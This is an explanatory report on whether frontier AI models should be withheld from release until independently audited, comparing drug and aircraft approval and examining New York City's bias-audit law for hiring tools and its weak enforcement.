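# Deployment gating: whether AI systems without an independent audit should be withheld from use

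## What it means to withhold an AI system until it is audited

A deployment gate is a rule that bars an AI system from use or sale until someone has completed a specified check or the system has passed it. Governments already apply such rules to medicines and aircraft. Some laws set a gate for particular uses of AI, and some companies set one for themselves, but no US federal law sets one for the most capable general-purpose models. The dispute is over a demanding form of gate that keeps a system out of use until an outside auditor has finished examining it.

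Suppose a company finished training a new model two weeks ago. Its own staff have tested the model and found nothing alarming. The outside auditor asked for eight weeks with the model, the training records and the staff, and has found no danger in the first two. Several large customers have contracts that start on the first of the month, and a competitor will probably release something comparable soon, so waiting another six weeks would set the company back. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off work on its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such a delay "very substantial" among firms that are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Whether the company in the example may release its model before the audit is finished depends on the rule it is under, and such rules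 differ a good deal.

### Testing, auditing and signing off

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might give the model questions about growing a dangerous pathogen, or a practice network to break into, and score the results. The tester can be the developer or an outsider. Outsiders mostly have black-box access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers but can't see its internals.

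An audit is an independent party's examination of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against a standard, with access to non-public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for an audit profession in AI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say an auditor might see model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training records, board minutes, the emails that approved a release, and interviews with staff. This access lets an audit find problems that an evaluation can miss. An evaluation could show that the example company's model refuses to help with a pathogen, but it would take something like an audit to discover that the refusals come from a filter the company switches off for its largest customers, or that staff ran the test five times and published the best run.

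The sign-off is the decision, by a named person or body, that an AI system may be released. It is separate from both testing and auditing. A company can test a model for months without an auditor seeing its records, and its chief executive can release the model despite a damning audit report unless a law or contract gives someone the power to stop it. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest inside companies, in which safety teams come under commercial pressure to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also borrow the accountancy term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and the more limited job that auditors have.

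The example company has an audit gap, which means that a required or expected audit is missing, is incomplete, or lacks enough time, access or independence. An audit that took place on schedule can still leave a gap if the developer chose what the auditor saw.

Much of what outsiders know about a new model comes from the developer's own documents. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. METR, a research organisation that itself tests models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. Both mostly concern frontier models,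 meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable available at the time. Brundage and colleagues limit the category to models within one year of the leading systems, so a model can drop out of it without changing.

Two government bodies also test frontier models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their pre-release tests have found problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. But both bodies need the developers' consent to test. In September, Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give UK AISI their new models to test. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* gives the US centre's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence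 (CAISSI); earlier documents call it CAISI. It has no permanent head, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports, as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* recounted.

### What counts as putting a system into use

In a public release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the system. A staged release goes to a few vetted users first or has some capabilities switched off. The example company could compromise by giving the model to three customers under contract while the auditor works.

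Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before or without public release. A gate at the point of sale does not cover it. The example company's engineers may have been using the model to write code since the day training ended. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover such use because a model can cause harm even if no customer ever sees it. Anthropic has announced a limit on its own internal use. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait a fixed 14 days, with no stated test for the model to pass, before using it in research to improve later models.

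Recalling an AI system means withdrawing it after it is in use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this by cutting off access. Once a developer has published a model's weights, recall is no longer possible because anyone may have copied them, so only a check before release can keep the model out of circulation.

News reports can blur these stages. Lotz described Anthropic's November decision as a delay in pre-training, the long and costly first stage of building a model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in general release. The Business Times used both descriptions in one article. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that the start of pre-training moved from November to January. If so, the company was postponing a model that did not yet exist rather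 than withholding a finished one.

### The five choices that define a gate

Anyone who writes a rule withholding AI systems until they are audited has to decide which systems it covers, who audits them, whether a system must pass the audit or only undergo it, who can block a release, and what happens if the auditor runs out of time.

A gating rule can define the systems it covers by their cost, revenue, capabilities or use. A bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revenue test suits the bill's purpose, which is to create a power to shut down systems already on the market, but it would be useless in a gate because an unreleased model has earned nothing.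 A capability test avoids that problem, though somebody then has to test the model to find out whether the gate applies to it. Developers also revise their models constantly, so if a rule covers only the first release, the version in use will soon differ from the one the auditor examined.

The checker can be the developer, a private auditor or a government agency. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, who can pay higher salaries and grow faster than an agency. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the National Security Agency to review models before release. He contends that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Both may be right about different parts of the job, since testing for weapons knowledge may call for classified information but reading a company's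 board minutes does not. How each is funded also matters. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget by América TeVé's account, and a private auditor paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy.

A rule can require an audit to be completed or to be passed. If it requires only completion, the company needs a finished report on release day, whatever the report concludes. The example company could receive a terrible report in week eight, release the model anyway, and still comply. Such a rule still has some force, because customers, insurers and courts can use the auditor's findings if they get to see them. If the rule requires a pass, somebody must first have written a standard that a model can fail. Checking a developer against its own promises is a poor substitute when the promises are trivial, a weakness that Brundage and colleagues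 acknowledge.

A company's own board, an agency, a minister or a court can hold the power to block a model. If release needs permission, the model stays off the market until an official grants it, but if the official has only a power to stop, the model can be released unless the official acts. The FRONTIER Act, another of the federal bills, would as introduced create a power to stop, letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The example company would probably have little to fear from that power, because the Secretary would need evidence of danger and an unfinished audit doesn't provide any.

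The expiry rule determines whether a developer may release a system or must keep waiting if the reviewer misses the deadline. Gottheimer's bill would give the government 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and would permit deployment if the government failed to complete its review in time, MeriTalk reported. Under such a rule, the developer knows that the review can last at most 60 days, but if the reviewer is understaffed, the public is exposed to unexamined models. If the block stays instead, the burden falls on the developer, whose product a slow agency can keep off the market indefinitely.

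Each of these choices shifts the balance between false clearances, which let a dangerous system into use, and false blocks, which withhold a safe one. If the quality of testing stays the same, a stricter gate reduces false clearances but increases false blocks. Better tests can reduce both. False blocks are also harder to notice, because the people who would have benefited from a safe system seldom learn that it was withheld, whereas a false clearance may end in a public disaster.

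### Two positions on the missing audit

One position is that no frontier model should be released without independent clearance, which means the example company would wait out the six weeks. Dario Amodei came close to this position in a June 2026 essay. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that government should have models tested and audited, with release "blocked or reversed" for those that fall short. He had earlier backed laws that mainly require transparency, but The Decoder reported that he now thought them insufficient, citing the effect of his company's Claude Mythos Preview model on cybersecurity. Supporters argue that a developer that profits from release is a bad judge of whether to release, and that a disclosure published on launch day reaches the public at the same time as the danger. They also argue that the rule must bind everyone, because otherwise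 careful firms lose ground to careless ones. Business Standard noted that OpenAI has similarly asked for common standards, so that companies that take longer over testing are not at a disadvantage. Not all supporters want an unlimited power to refuse release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a power to block but also warns against heavy-handed regulation.

The opposing position is release by default, with disclosure, monitoring and liability in place of prior permission. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 adopts the first part, release by default. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government early access to their models and disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. Trump had pulled back from signing an earlier draft over concerns about US competitiveness, according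 to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Delay also hurts domestic customers, who go without a useful system because of a danger that nobody has shown. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. An audit before launch also goes out of date quickly, because developers change their systems and users find new uses for them. That is a reason to focus on monitoring systems in use and making developers pay for harm. On this view, the example company releases its model on the first of the month, tells customers that the audit is unfinished, and answers in court if the model does damage.

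As of December 2026, federal testing of frontier models in the United States is still voluntary, and so are the audits in the accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas from the competing bills could become law. Democrats take control of both houses in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any bill they pass will go to Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

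## Approval before sale for medicines and aircraft

Both sides of the argument over AI audits can cite the history of approving medicines and aircraft. Since 1938 US law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and no new airliner design may carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved it. Amodei appealed to this record when he compared frontier models to aircraft and drugs. But some useful drugs arrived late or never, and two airliners of the same design crashed after the design had passed a five-year review.

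### How a medicine reaches the US market

The company that wants to sell a drug, called the sponsor, must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. The FDA can refuse approval without proving that the drug is dangerous. The sponsor must satisfy the agency before testing a product on people and again before selling it, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of whether the FDA's methods would suit AI.

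A drug's sponsor first studies a promising compound's toxicity and dose in the laboratory, then tests it on people in phases. The first phase usually involves a few dozen volunteers and looks for side effects and a tolerable dose. The second tests whether the drug seems to help patients with the disease, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, often thousands. A drug that does badly in one phase normally goes no further, so a dangerous one should harm few people. The sponsor and the FDA agree on the protocol beforehand, which makes it harder for the sponsor to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

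The sponsor then files a new drug application with all its results. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI models, a team of FDA experts has six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug and can investigate the sponsor's claims during that time. The FDA continues to monitor the drug after approval.

Congress built this system in response to disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The 1938 law that followed made companies submit evidence of safety, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, after which the company could sell it. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials to show that a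 drug is effective as well as safe.

### What drug approval prevented and what it cost

Thalidomide, a drug that doctors in many countries prescribed to pregnant women, led to the 1962 amendments. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports an estimated 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths worldwide, and deformities in another 20,000 children. *Certified Safe* gives 17 abnormal births for the United States, where Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve the drug. She refused because the maker's safety data did not satisfy her, before anyone had established that the drug caused birth defects. If she had needed proof of danger to block it, she would have had to let it through.

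Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the money that the 1962 amendments saved patients on useless drugs with the benefits patients lost because fewer good drugs appeared. He measured those benefits mainly by consumer surplus, the gap between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. He found that the losses greatly exceeded the savings, and put the law's net effect at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

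Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring magazine profile of Peltzman, gave the estimates behind that figure. He estimated that the amendments had halved the number of new drugs a year without reducing the incidence of ineffective ones, and had doubled the cost of developing a drug. He put the net cost of the sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented at $300 million to $400 million a year. Critics of the FDA called the slowdown the "drug lag". According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, approvals of innovative drugs fell from an average of 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70, and developing a drug in 1976 cost 10 to 20 times what it had in the early 1960s. Peltzman's data stopped before 1976, but he attributed only a doubling of the cost to the amendments, so the full increase probably overstates their effect.

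His findings were unpopular. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive described the policy community's reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly", and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*. The estimate's obvious weak point is that it relies on a before-and-after comparison. Drug discovery might have slowed after 1962 anyway, because chemists had found the easy compounds or because thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. A comparison with a country that kept looser rules would help separate the causes. It is also hard to value drugs that nobody developed.

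Peltzman measured the effect of the 1962 amendments, which mainly added a requirement to prove that a drug works. The FDA already had the power to refuse unsafe drugs, and Kelsey used it against thalidomide. Even if Peltzman was right about the size of the loss, his result is therefore evidence against making an existing gate much more demanding, but little evidence about whether to have a safety gate at all. Competition also suffered. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation had raised the cost and risk of developing drugs, and that innovation had become concentrated in large multinational companies.

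### How aircraft makers check their own designs

An aircraft maker also has to show that its plane meets the regulations before it can sell it. The maker proposes a design, agrees with the FAA on how to show compliance, and tests prototypes on the ground and in the air. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. In *How Does the FAA Certify Aircraft?*, the FAA says that certifying a new type takes five to nine years, and certifying a changed version of an approved type usually takes three to five.

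Federal law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of this design checking on its behalf, so an engineer employed by Boeing can represent the government. The FAA defends the practice, saying it has been a vital part of the safety system since the 1920s. It maintains that delegation makes more expertise available, that its own staff stay involved with anything new, and that it has never allowed companies to certify themselves.

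The Boeing 737 MAX is the main evidence against that defence. Boeing had fitted the plane with larger engines, which made it unstable in some conditions, and compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and it forced the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed the same way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 passengers and crew.

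The FAA had spent about five years certifying the plane, and its experts had tested MCAS in flight, but they lacked information that people inside Boeing had. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that in 2016 a Boeing employee acting for the FAA had raised concerns inside the company but had not passed them on to the agency. The concerns such representatives raised included repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. Boeing also withheld a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, a situation he considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the test.

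Boeing was under commercial pressure throughout the programme because it was trying to catch up with a rival Airbus model. According to a 2013 internal email, an employee representing the FAA agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system. This would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report, and they examined delegation only at Boeing, so it doesn't show that delegation fails at every manufacturer. Delegation was also not the only fault. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and moving the checks back inside the agency would not have solved that problem. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence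 that the regulations were defective.

The FAA has since tested one part of the arrangement. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX. From September 2025 the company and the agency issued them on alternating weeks, and in July 2026 the agency gave the whole task back to Boeing because the two had found comparable production quality (FAA 2026). The result is reassuring about inspections of finished planes, but the comparison didn't cover design, and MCAS was a design flaw. For the MAX-7, a smaller version, the agency itself did or directly reviewed significant safety-critical design work. Certification took almost a decade, according to an FAA statement of August 2026.

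### When a gate is worth the wait

A calculation can compare the harm that a gate prevents with the benefits it delays. Suppose a system that is ready for release has a probability q of having a serious flaw, which would cause harm H. Each month of use is worth B to society, and the review takes T months. The audit finds a serious flaw, if there is one, with probability s, and raises a false alarm about a sound system with probability f. After any alarm, the developer needs another R months to repair the system or show that it is sound, and then releases it.

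Compared with immediate release, the gate prevents the harm H if the system is flawed and the audit catches the flaw. The chance of both is qs, so the expected gain is qsH. Every system waits for the review, which costs BT. The total chance of an alarm is qs for flawed systems plus (1 − q)f for sound ones, and each alarm costs a further BR. Hence:

Net value of the gate = qsH − BT − [qs + (1 − q)f]BR

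In an invented example, an AI system has a 2 percent chance of a flaw that would cause $100 billion of harm, and its benefits are worth $1 billion a month. The audit delays release by one month, and an alarm adds two more. If the audit catches 60 percent of flaws and raises false alarms on 10 percent of sound systems, the gate prevents $1.2 billion of expected harm. But the review loses $1 billion of benefits and the alarms lose an expected $0.22 billion, for a net loss of about $0.02 billion. If the audit catches 80 percent of flaws, the gate has a net gain of about $0.37 billion. The gate breaks even at a detection rate of about 61 percent. The table uses other assumptions.

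| Assumptions | Net value of the gate |
|---|---|
| Starting figures (60% of flaws caught) | −$0.02bn |
| 80% of flaws caught | +$0.37bn |
| False alarms on 5% of sound systems instead of 10% | +$0.08bn |
| 3% chance of a flaw instead of 2% | +$0.57bn |
| Two months of review instead of one | −$1.02bn |
| Two months of review by a perfect audit | −$0.04bn |

So whether a gate is worth having depends on how good the audit is. A long review can still be a poor one. The FAA spent five years on the MAX and missed what mattered most about MCAS. If a rule holds a system back while nobody examines it, s is zero and each month of waiting loses B. The rule's only benefit is then that it presses the developer to get an audit. Even for a perfect audit, the benefit here roughly equals the loss from waiting if the audit takes two months, which is about as long as the auditor wanted in the opening example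 of the company with a new model.

The calculation is also very sensitive to q, the chance of a flaw. Raising q by one percentage point adds more value than the improvement in the audit does, and nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophic flaw in a new AI model to within a point. People who disagree about gates may mostly be disagreeing about q and H.

The formula leaves out several things, and probably the most important is that some harm is irreversible. It treats H as a sum of money to weigh against other sums, but nobody can bring back the dead or retrieve published model weights, whereas a developer can release a delayed system next month. This is a reason to accept a gate even if the formula gives it a slightly negative value.

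It also leaves out who bears the loss. The developer receives part of B, while H may fall on strangers, so a developer weighing only its own gains and losses will release too early unless the law makes it pay for the harm. An official has an incentive to be too cautious, because the public notices false clearances more than false blocks.

The formula also leaves out learning from use. Some flaws appear only when many people use a system, so a month of review delays their discovery too. A staged release can reveal some of these flaws while fewer people are at risk. In addition, the formula counts only delays to systems that already exist. Peltzman's main concern was the drugs that companies never developed because approval cost too much, and the benefits of those drugs are lost permanently.

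### How far drug and aircraft approval fits AI

*Certified Safe* uses the term "approval regulation" for rules under which a firm needs a regulator's approval, based on experiments that demonstrate a product's safety, before it may sell the product or, in some cases, even develop it. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell discussed the pitfalls and plausibility of applying this approach to frontier models in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* and *Safe before sale* both support doing so, with reservations.

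The easiest part of medicine and aircraft approval to apply to AI is the requirement that developers prove their product is safe. Developers know far more about their models than any outsider, and if they can't sell without evidence of safety, they have a reason to produce it and share it. *Certified Safe* adds that building a frontier model resembles building an airliner, since both involve a design phase, an expensive build and a testable prototype before release. There are also few frontier models to review, because in 2024 the most capable ones already cost over $100 million to train.

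Under its scheme, a developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training began. During training, the developer and the regulator would draw up a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The regulator would verify the results and then set the conditions of use. Requiring permission before training is meant to guard against developers using a model internally without approval and against theft, since a thief who copies the weights can use the model as if he had trained it himself.

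The comparison with medicines is weaker for general-purpose AI models. A drug trial tests a stated use, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA considers only whether a product safely does what its maker claims. The developer of a general-purpose model makes no such limited claim. The institute doesn't think breadth alone rules out approval, because the FDA can regulate software with many medical uses as long as experts understand how it might hurt someone. Experts mostly lacked that understanding of general-purpose models in 2023, when the institute called risk modelling "poor or non-existent".

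Frequent updates cause problems even in the older industries. The FDA clears some medical devices by comparing them with one already approved, and over several generations the products can drift far from the original. The Boeing 737 MAX was a modified version of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. AI developers revise their models far more often than Boeing revises its planes. If each revision needs a full review, the public incurs BT again every time. If small revisions are approved by comparison with the last version, reviewers become less likely to catch a flaw as the changes add up.

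AI also has no agreed equivalent of a trial endpoint, the outcome that a drug trial measures to decide whether the drug worked, such as how long patients survive. Once a drug trial has an endpoint, statisticians can calculate before it starts how likely it is to detect an effect of a given size. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of demonstrable requirements and of reliable experiments to test them among the main obstacles to its own scheme. This may be the most serious difference, because without an agreed measure of failure nobody can say whether an AI audit would catch 60 percent of serious flaws or 80 percent.

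These difficulties have led to disagreement about where the gate should go. The AI Now Institute (2024), a US policy research group, argued that the FDA's approach applies most directly to particular applications, where safety and effectiveness are easiest to check. It said that identifying every possible harm from a base model in advance might be intractable, and suggested that financial regulation might be a better guide. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a gate with third-party audits at the base model, because risks spread most widely from there, and a second gate for high-risk applications. A check on a hospital's diagnostic tool would be easier to design, but it would not stop a criminal from using the underlying model to break into computers. A regulator worried about misuse therefore has to examine the base model, even if the tests are worse.

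Resources are another obstacle. The FDA had about 18,000 staff in 2022 and a budget of $8 billion in 2023, about 800 times CAISI's funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs could favour large companies, as they have in medicines, and suggests lighter requirements for smaller developers with fewer users. For a frontier developer, the delay would probably matter more than the expense. A six-to-ten-month review like the FDA's would take up most of the year in which a model counts as frontier under Brundage and colleagues' definition.

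## New York City's ban on hiring tools without a bias audit

New York City restricts one narrow use of AI, the software that employers use to sort job applicants. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. More than three years after enforcement began, no one knows how many employers comply.

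The law bars employers from using a hiring tool without a bias audit, but no official has to approve the tool first. The employer hires an auditor, posts a summary of the results and starts using the tool. The city can fine the employer later for skipping a step. If the audit is late, the employer has to wait or sort the applications another way.

### Which tools and jobs the law covers

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lists three conditions for a covered tool. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, help an employer make employment decisions, and substantially assist or replace human discretion. Employment decisions include early screening as well as the final choice.

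The last condition excludes the most tools. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, a tool meets it only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence. Suppose two companies rent the same résumé-scoring program. One rejects everybody who scores below 60, so it needs an audit. The other counts the score equally with an interview and a writing sample, so it can use the program without an audit, and its applicants don't get the law's protection.

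The job must also be linked to the city, usually because the employee works at least part of the time in an office there or has a remote job associated with one. Software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position.

### Auditors, notices and fines

An auditor is not independent if they work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either, or took part in using, developing or distributing the tool. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an independent audit of its own product and share it with customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure an audit took place.

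At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A notice on the company's careers page is enough. The notice must also explain how to request a reasonable accommodation, for example for a disability, but applicants have no general right to a human reviewer instead of the tool.

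The fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Fines can accrue daily, so a violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't say whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the total fine is unclear.

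### The impact ratio

The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

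Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28. Men are the most-selected group, so their impact ratio is 1, and the ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

US enforcement agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a convention called the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example would have had to advance 32 women to meet it. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). Neither a ratio of 0.70 nor one of 0.85 settles whether a tool discriminates unlawfully.

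Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer in the example can publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool. According to the city's guide, the law requires no specific action on the results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The gate therefore requires a completed audit but not a passing result. The law's designers expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and vendors to improve their products to keep their customers.

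### What the published audits contain

To find out whether employers were publishing audit reports and notices, Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell University students to the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They asked the students to search as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings and asking employers to correct any mistakes, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

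The researchers could not tell how many of the roughly 95 percent of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have a damaging report that it prefers to keep private. Because these cases look the same from outside, outsiders can count employers that comply but can't identify those that don't, a condition the researchers call "null compliance".

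The search may have missed some compliance, so the true number could be somewhat higher. Because the students did not submit applications, they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The sample also came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and other employers may behave differently. However, an applicant would have had the same trouble finding the documents.

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98 percent used applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies violated it.

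Their collection shows how little an audit can reveal when the law requires only a finished report. The law lets auditors use test data when a tool has too little historical data, and some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their audits did not measure the hiring tool. Other audits pooled data from several employers, often without showing how much came from the employer that posted the report. An employer could therefore publish reassuring figures that mostly reflected other companies' hiring.

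Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the earlier example, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 28 / 150, or about 0.19, and the impact ratio would drop to 0.47. If the tool advanced all 50 women instead, the ratio would be 1.30. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to one group, which they admit is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28 percent.

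The results in the larger collection were worse than an earlier count had suggested. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, whereas 53 percent of audits in the larger collection had at least one. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because each audit contains many ratios and is included in the 53 percent if any one of them is below 0.8. The larger collection still shows that some employers will publish unfavorable results, though not how many others withheld them.

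### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

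The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's files and made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline. According to DLA Piper, the hotline misdirected 75 percent of the calls about hiring tools, and those calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and public posting. The department had made little use of its formal workbook for such reviews or of the help available from the city's technology office.

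All 32 companies the department checked came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so it did not check employers that had posted nothing. Even among these companies, which had at least tried to comply, the Comptroller found about one potential violation for every two companies.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

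### Why so few audits appeared

One explanation is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues contacted the employers in their study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Many may have been right, but nobody checked, and an employer can avoid coverage by describing its hiring process differently, without changing the software. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

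This can't be the whole explanation, because some employers knew that the law applied and still didn't publish their audit results. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said they had clients who paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the results. Self-assessment also doesn't explain the defects in the audits that employers did publish.

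The city's reliance on complaints explains more of this. Applicants can complain about an unaudited tool only if they know the employer used one. They would mainly learn that from the notice, but an employer that skips the audit has good reason to skip the notice too. Complaints would therefore have been rare even if the hotline had worked perfectly, so their rarity is poor evidence that employers were complying.

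Sources disagree about whether the department could have looked for violations proactively. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. Both could be partly right if the department may open a case on its own initiative but can't easily force a silent employer to reveal how it weighs a tool's scores, which is the information that coverage depends on.

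Self-assessment is probably the more basic of the two faults. Even with more inspectors and a better hotline, the city would struggle to tell employers that are breaking the law from those the law doesn't cover. It could find out by examining the hiring systems of a random sample of employers that haven't posted an audit, which neither the researchers nor the Comptroller did. Wright and colleagues propose a simpler law that would cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers file their audits with the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. Together, these changes would make missing audits much easier to spot. The scope problem should be smaller for laws requiring audits of frontier developers, since there are few such companies and they announce their models.

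### The employers' and vendors' case

Employers have a serious objection to the publication requirement. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.70 gives every rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit, and the law offers no protection in return. Wright and colleagues suggest that a lawyer may reasonably advise a client to risk the city's fine instead. The fines may be large enough to deter this, since a year of violations could in theory cost an employer more than the $365,000 the EEOC obtained in 2023 in its first settlement over automated hiring bias. But employers also consider their chance of paying a fine, which was close to zero in the law's first two years.

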